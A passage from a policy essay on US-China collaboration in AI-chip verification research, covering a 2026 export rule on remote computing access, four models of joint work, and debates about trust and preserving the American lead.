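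Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 Nvidia H100s. A research cluster with 16 H100s would use about 2% of that limit. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit also applies across linked data centres, so splitting a larger cluster between them would not avoid it.

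Other parts of the rule could affect even a small experiment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists new licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned recipients. The rule also covers software and technology associated with the chips. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule requires a licence for using remote access to train or supply models for Chinese entities.

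The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. A lead institution should use that time to request a narrow exemption for verification research, with a limit on the number of chips and a list of approved partners. Without the exemption, its lawyers would have to work out which parts of a joint experiment need a licence, and a cautious university might withdraw.

### Four ways to work together

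| Arrangement | Share | Withhold | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel research with published designs | Designs, code, error rates and repaired flaws | Unrepaired flaws and manufacturers' secrets | After a year, nobody in the other country has tested or criticised a design |
| Exchange of test protocols | Definitions, test plans and recordings of open models | Companies' own workloads and disguises reserved for later tests | Each side's tools pass only its own tests |
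| Joint experiment on a low-stakes cluster | Access to one small server, and all raw readings from it | The newest chips, customers' data and intelligence agencies' attacks | Either side refuses to let the other open a device |
| Work hosted by a third country | The same, plus the host's log of visits and repairs | The same, plus each side's private analysis | Licences do not arrive, or governments send diplomats and no engineers |

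Parallel research needs no agreement between governments. The lead institution publishes its designs, and Chinese teams build or attack them on their own hardware. American export rules generally do not cover information that is already public, so the legal risk is low as long as the designs contain nothing that a manufacturer supplied in confidence. The Center for American Progress recommends that both countries publish research on keeping AI under control, and thinks the United States might benefit even if China published nothing. The case for publishing alone is weaker for verification, because it would not reveal whether Chinese officials would accept the tools. The lead institution could invite a Chinese university to repeat a specific experiment, which would at least get a response.

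Exchanging protocols would fit most easily into the official talks, since Bessent already expects to discuss testing methods. The first exercise suggested for the Network, in which institutes exchange power recordings of 40 jobs, would also work with China if each country recorded its own chips. Suppose half the jobs are training, and an American tool sorts 38 of the American recordings correctly but only 24 of the Chinese ones. Guessing would get about 20 right, so the designers would learn with little effort that their tool was nearly useless in China. Recordings of open models should raise few export problems, but the lead should leave out notes on the inner workings of controlled chips, which could raise serious ones.

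A joint experiment would test whether each side can inspect the other's machines. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to build, among other things, small clusters that both sides can physically secure. The experiment could use a server with American chips in the United States and another with Chinese chips in China, much as the Joint Verification Experiment used one explosion in each participating country. Each team would fit its own meters to the other's server and try to detect violations of a mock agreement. No AI chips would cross a border, although the meters might need clearance. The American host would also need legal advice before showing its server to Chinese visitors, because US law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. The teams should run published models, and delete anything they train, to avoid breaking the rule on supplying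 models to Chinese entities.

These servers would hold nothing worth stealing, which makes the experiment easier to approve but less realistic. It could test whether two teams can install devices, interpret the readings the same way and investigate an alarm without falling out, but not whether a developer would allow the same devices near its best model.

A neutral host could guard the equipment between visits so neither side could tamper with it unobserved. In *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, Bill Bishop proposes that senior officials meet every quarter in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland, with working groups active between meetings and joint research where appropriate. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes subgroups that include technical officials and company representatives. Either dialogue could include a verification group.

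Singapore now looks less convenient as a host than it did earlier in 2026. Sending even one server of advanced chips there might require an American licence. In November, Singapore also signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains with the United States, Britain and seven other countries. Asked about it, Mao Ning of the Chinese foreign ministry said that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI. Switzerland did not sign the declaration and is not among the five countries with new licence requirements. But Switzerland would have to find a laboratory, guards and engineers, while Singapore already has an institute with relevant skills.

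Publishing designs and exchanging recordings could begin early in 2027 at little cost. A joint experiment should wait until a Chinese ministry names someone who can approve access to a server, because a university might promise access and be unable to provide it. If the two governments cannot agree to visit each other's sites, holding the experiment in a third country becomes worth the extra trouble.

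### Is an agreement too far off to prepare for?

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, believes binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably not possible now. He instead proposes "AI safety in parallel" and treats a binding agreement as a bonus. Each country would make its own systems safer for its own security, whatever the other does. Officials would share some warnings and testing methods, and unofficial meetings would handle less sensitive subjects. American officials could not take their Chinese counterparts at their word, but a detailed conversation would often reveal whether the Chinese side had thought seriously about a risk.

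Asia Society is similarly cautious. It expects the dialogue to take at least one or two years and to produce a flexible mix of technical exchanges and modest confidence-building measures rather than a single treaty.

This is a good reason to avoid promising ministers a treaty, but a weaker reason to postpone the research. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough, and that governments would then have to adapt quickly. They could not do that if the tools still needed several years of work. Publishing designs and exchanging protocols would also fit his proposal, because both would show how seriously the other side's engineers take the problem.

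Experts also disagree about whether trust has to come first. George Chen of the Asia Group, an advisory firm, said in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the substance of the talks would come only after the two sides had built mutual trust. Dong thinks this order is wrong, because Cold War arms control used monitoring where trust was missing. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint makes sense for either side only if it is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Cold War experience partly supports Dong. Monitoring can replace trust in a rival's promises, but engineers still need enough goodwill to be given access, and a small experiment could build that goodwill.

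### Would working with China cost the United States its lead?

Trump expressed this fear in September when he said that the United States led by at least a year. He added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a slowdown but believes that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous.

The fear is partly justified, since joint work could expose flaws in American chips and Chinese officials might use it to press for looser export controls. But the research would not slow any American laboratory, because two servers and a few dozen recordings take nothing away from frontier training. The danger comes from what the lead institution shares, which it can control item by item.

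*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends extending America's lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations, while speeding up verification and keeping diplomacy available. Keeping the lead and developing verification can conflict in practice, as the timing of the export rule showed, but a government with a lead can use the time to find out what it could check. Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". With working verification tools, an American president could check whether China had paused instead of assuming that it wouldn't.

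Chinese officials, by contrast, have objected to measures that could stop China from catching up, and an equal limit on training might preserve an American lead. Verification cannot settle whether such a limit would be fair, but it could meet CCTV's second condition, because the same devices would check American and Chinese companies. A lead institution that wanted Chinese engineers to take part could offer to have an American or British data centre inspected first.

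The lead institution should also decide in advance when to stop. Sheehan says that the United States should walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety measures for looser chip controls. The lead could apply the same rule to research by refusing requests for hardware that an agreed test doesn't need. A Chinese institute could reasonably decide to leave if the Americans kept asking about its chips but never let anyone examine their own.
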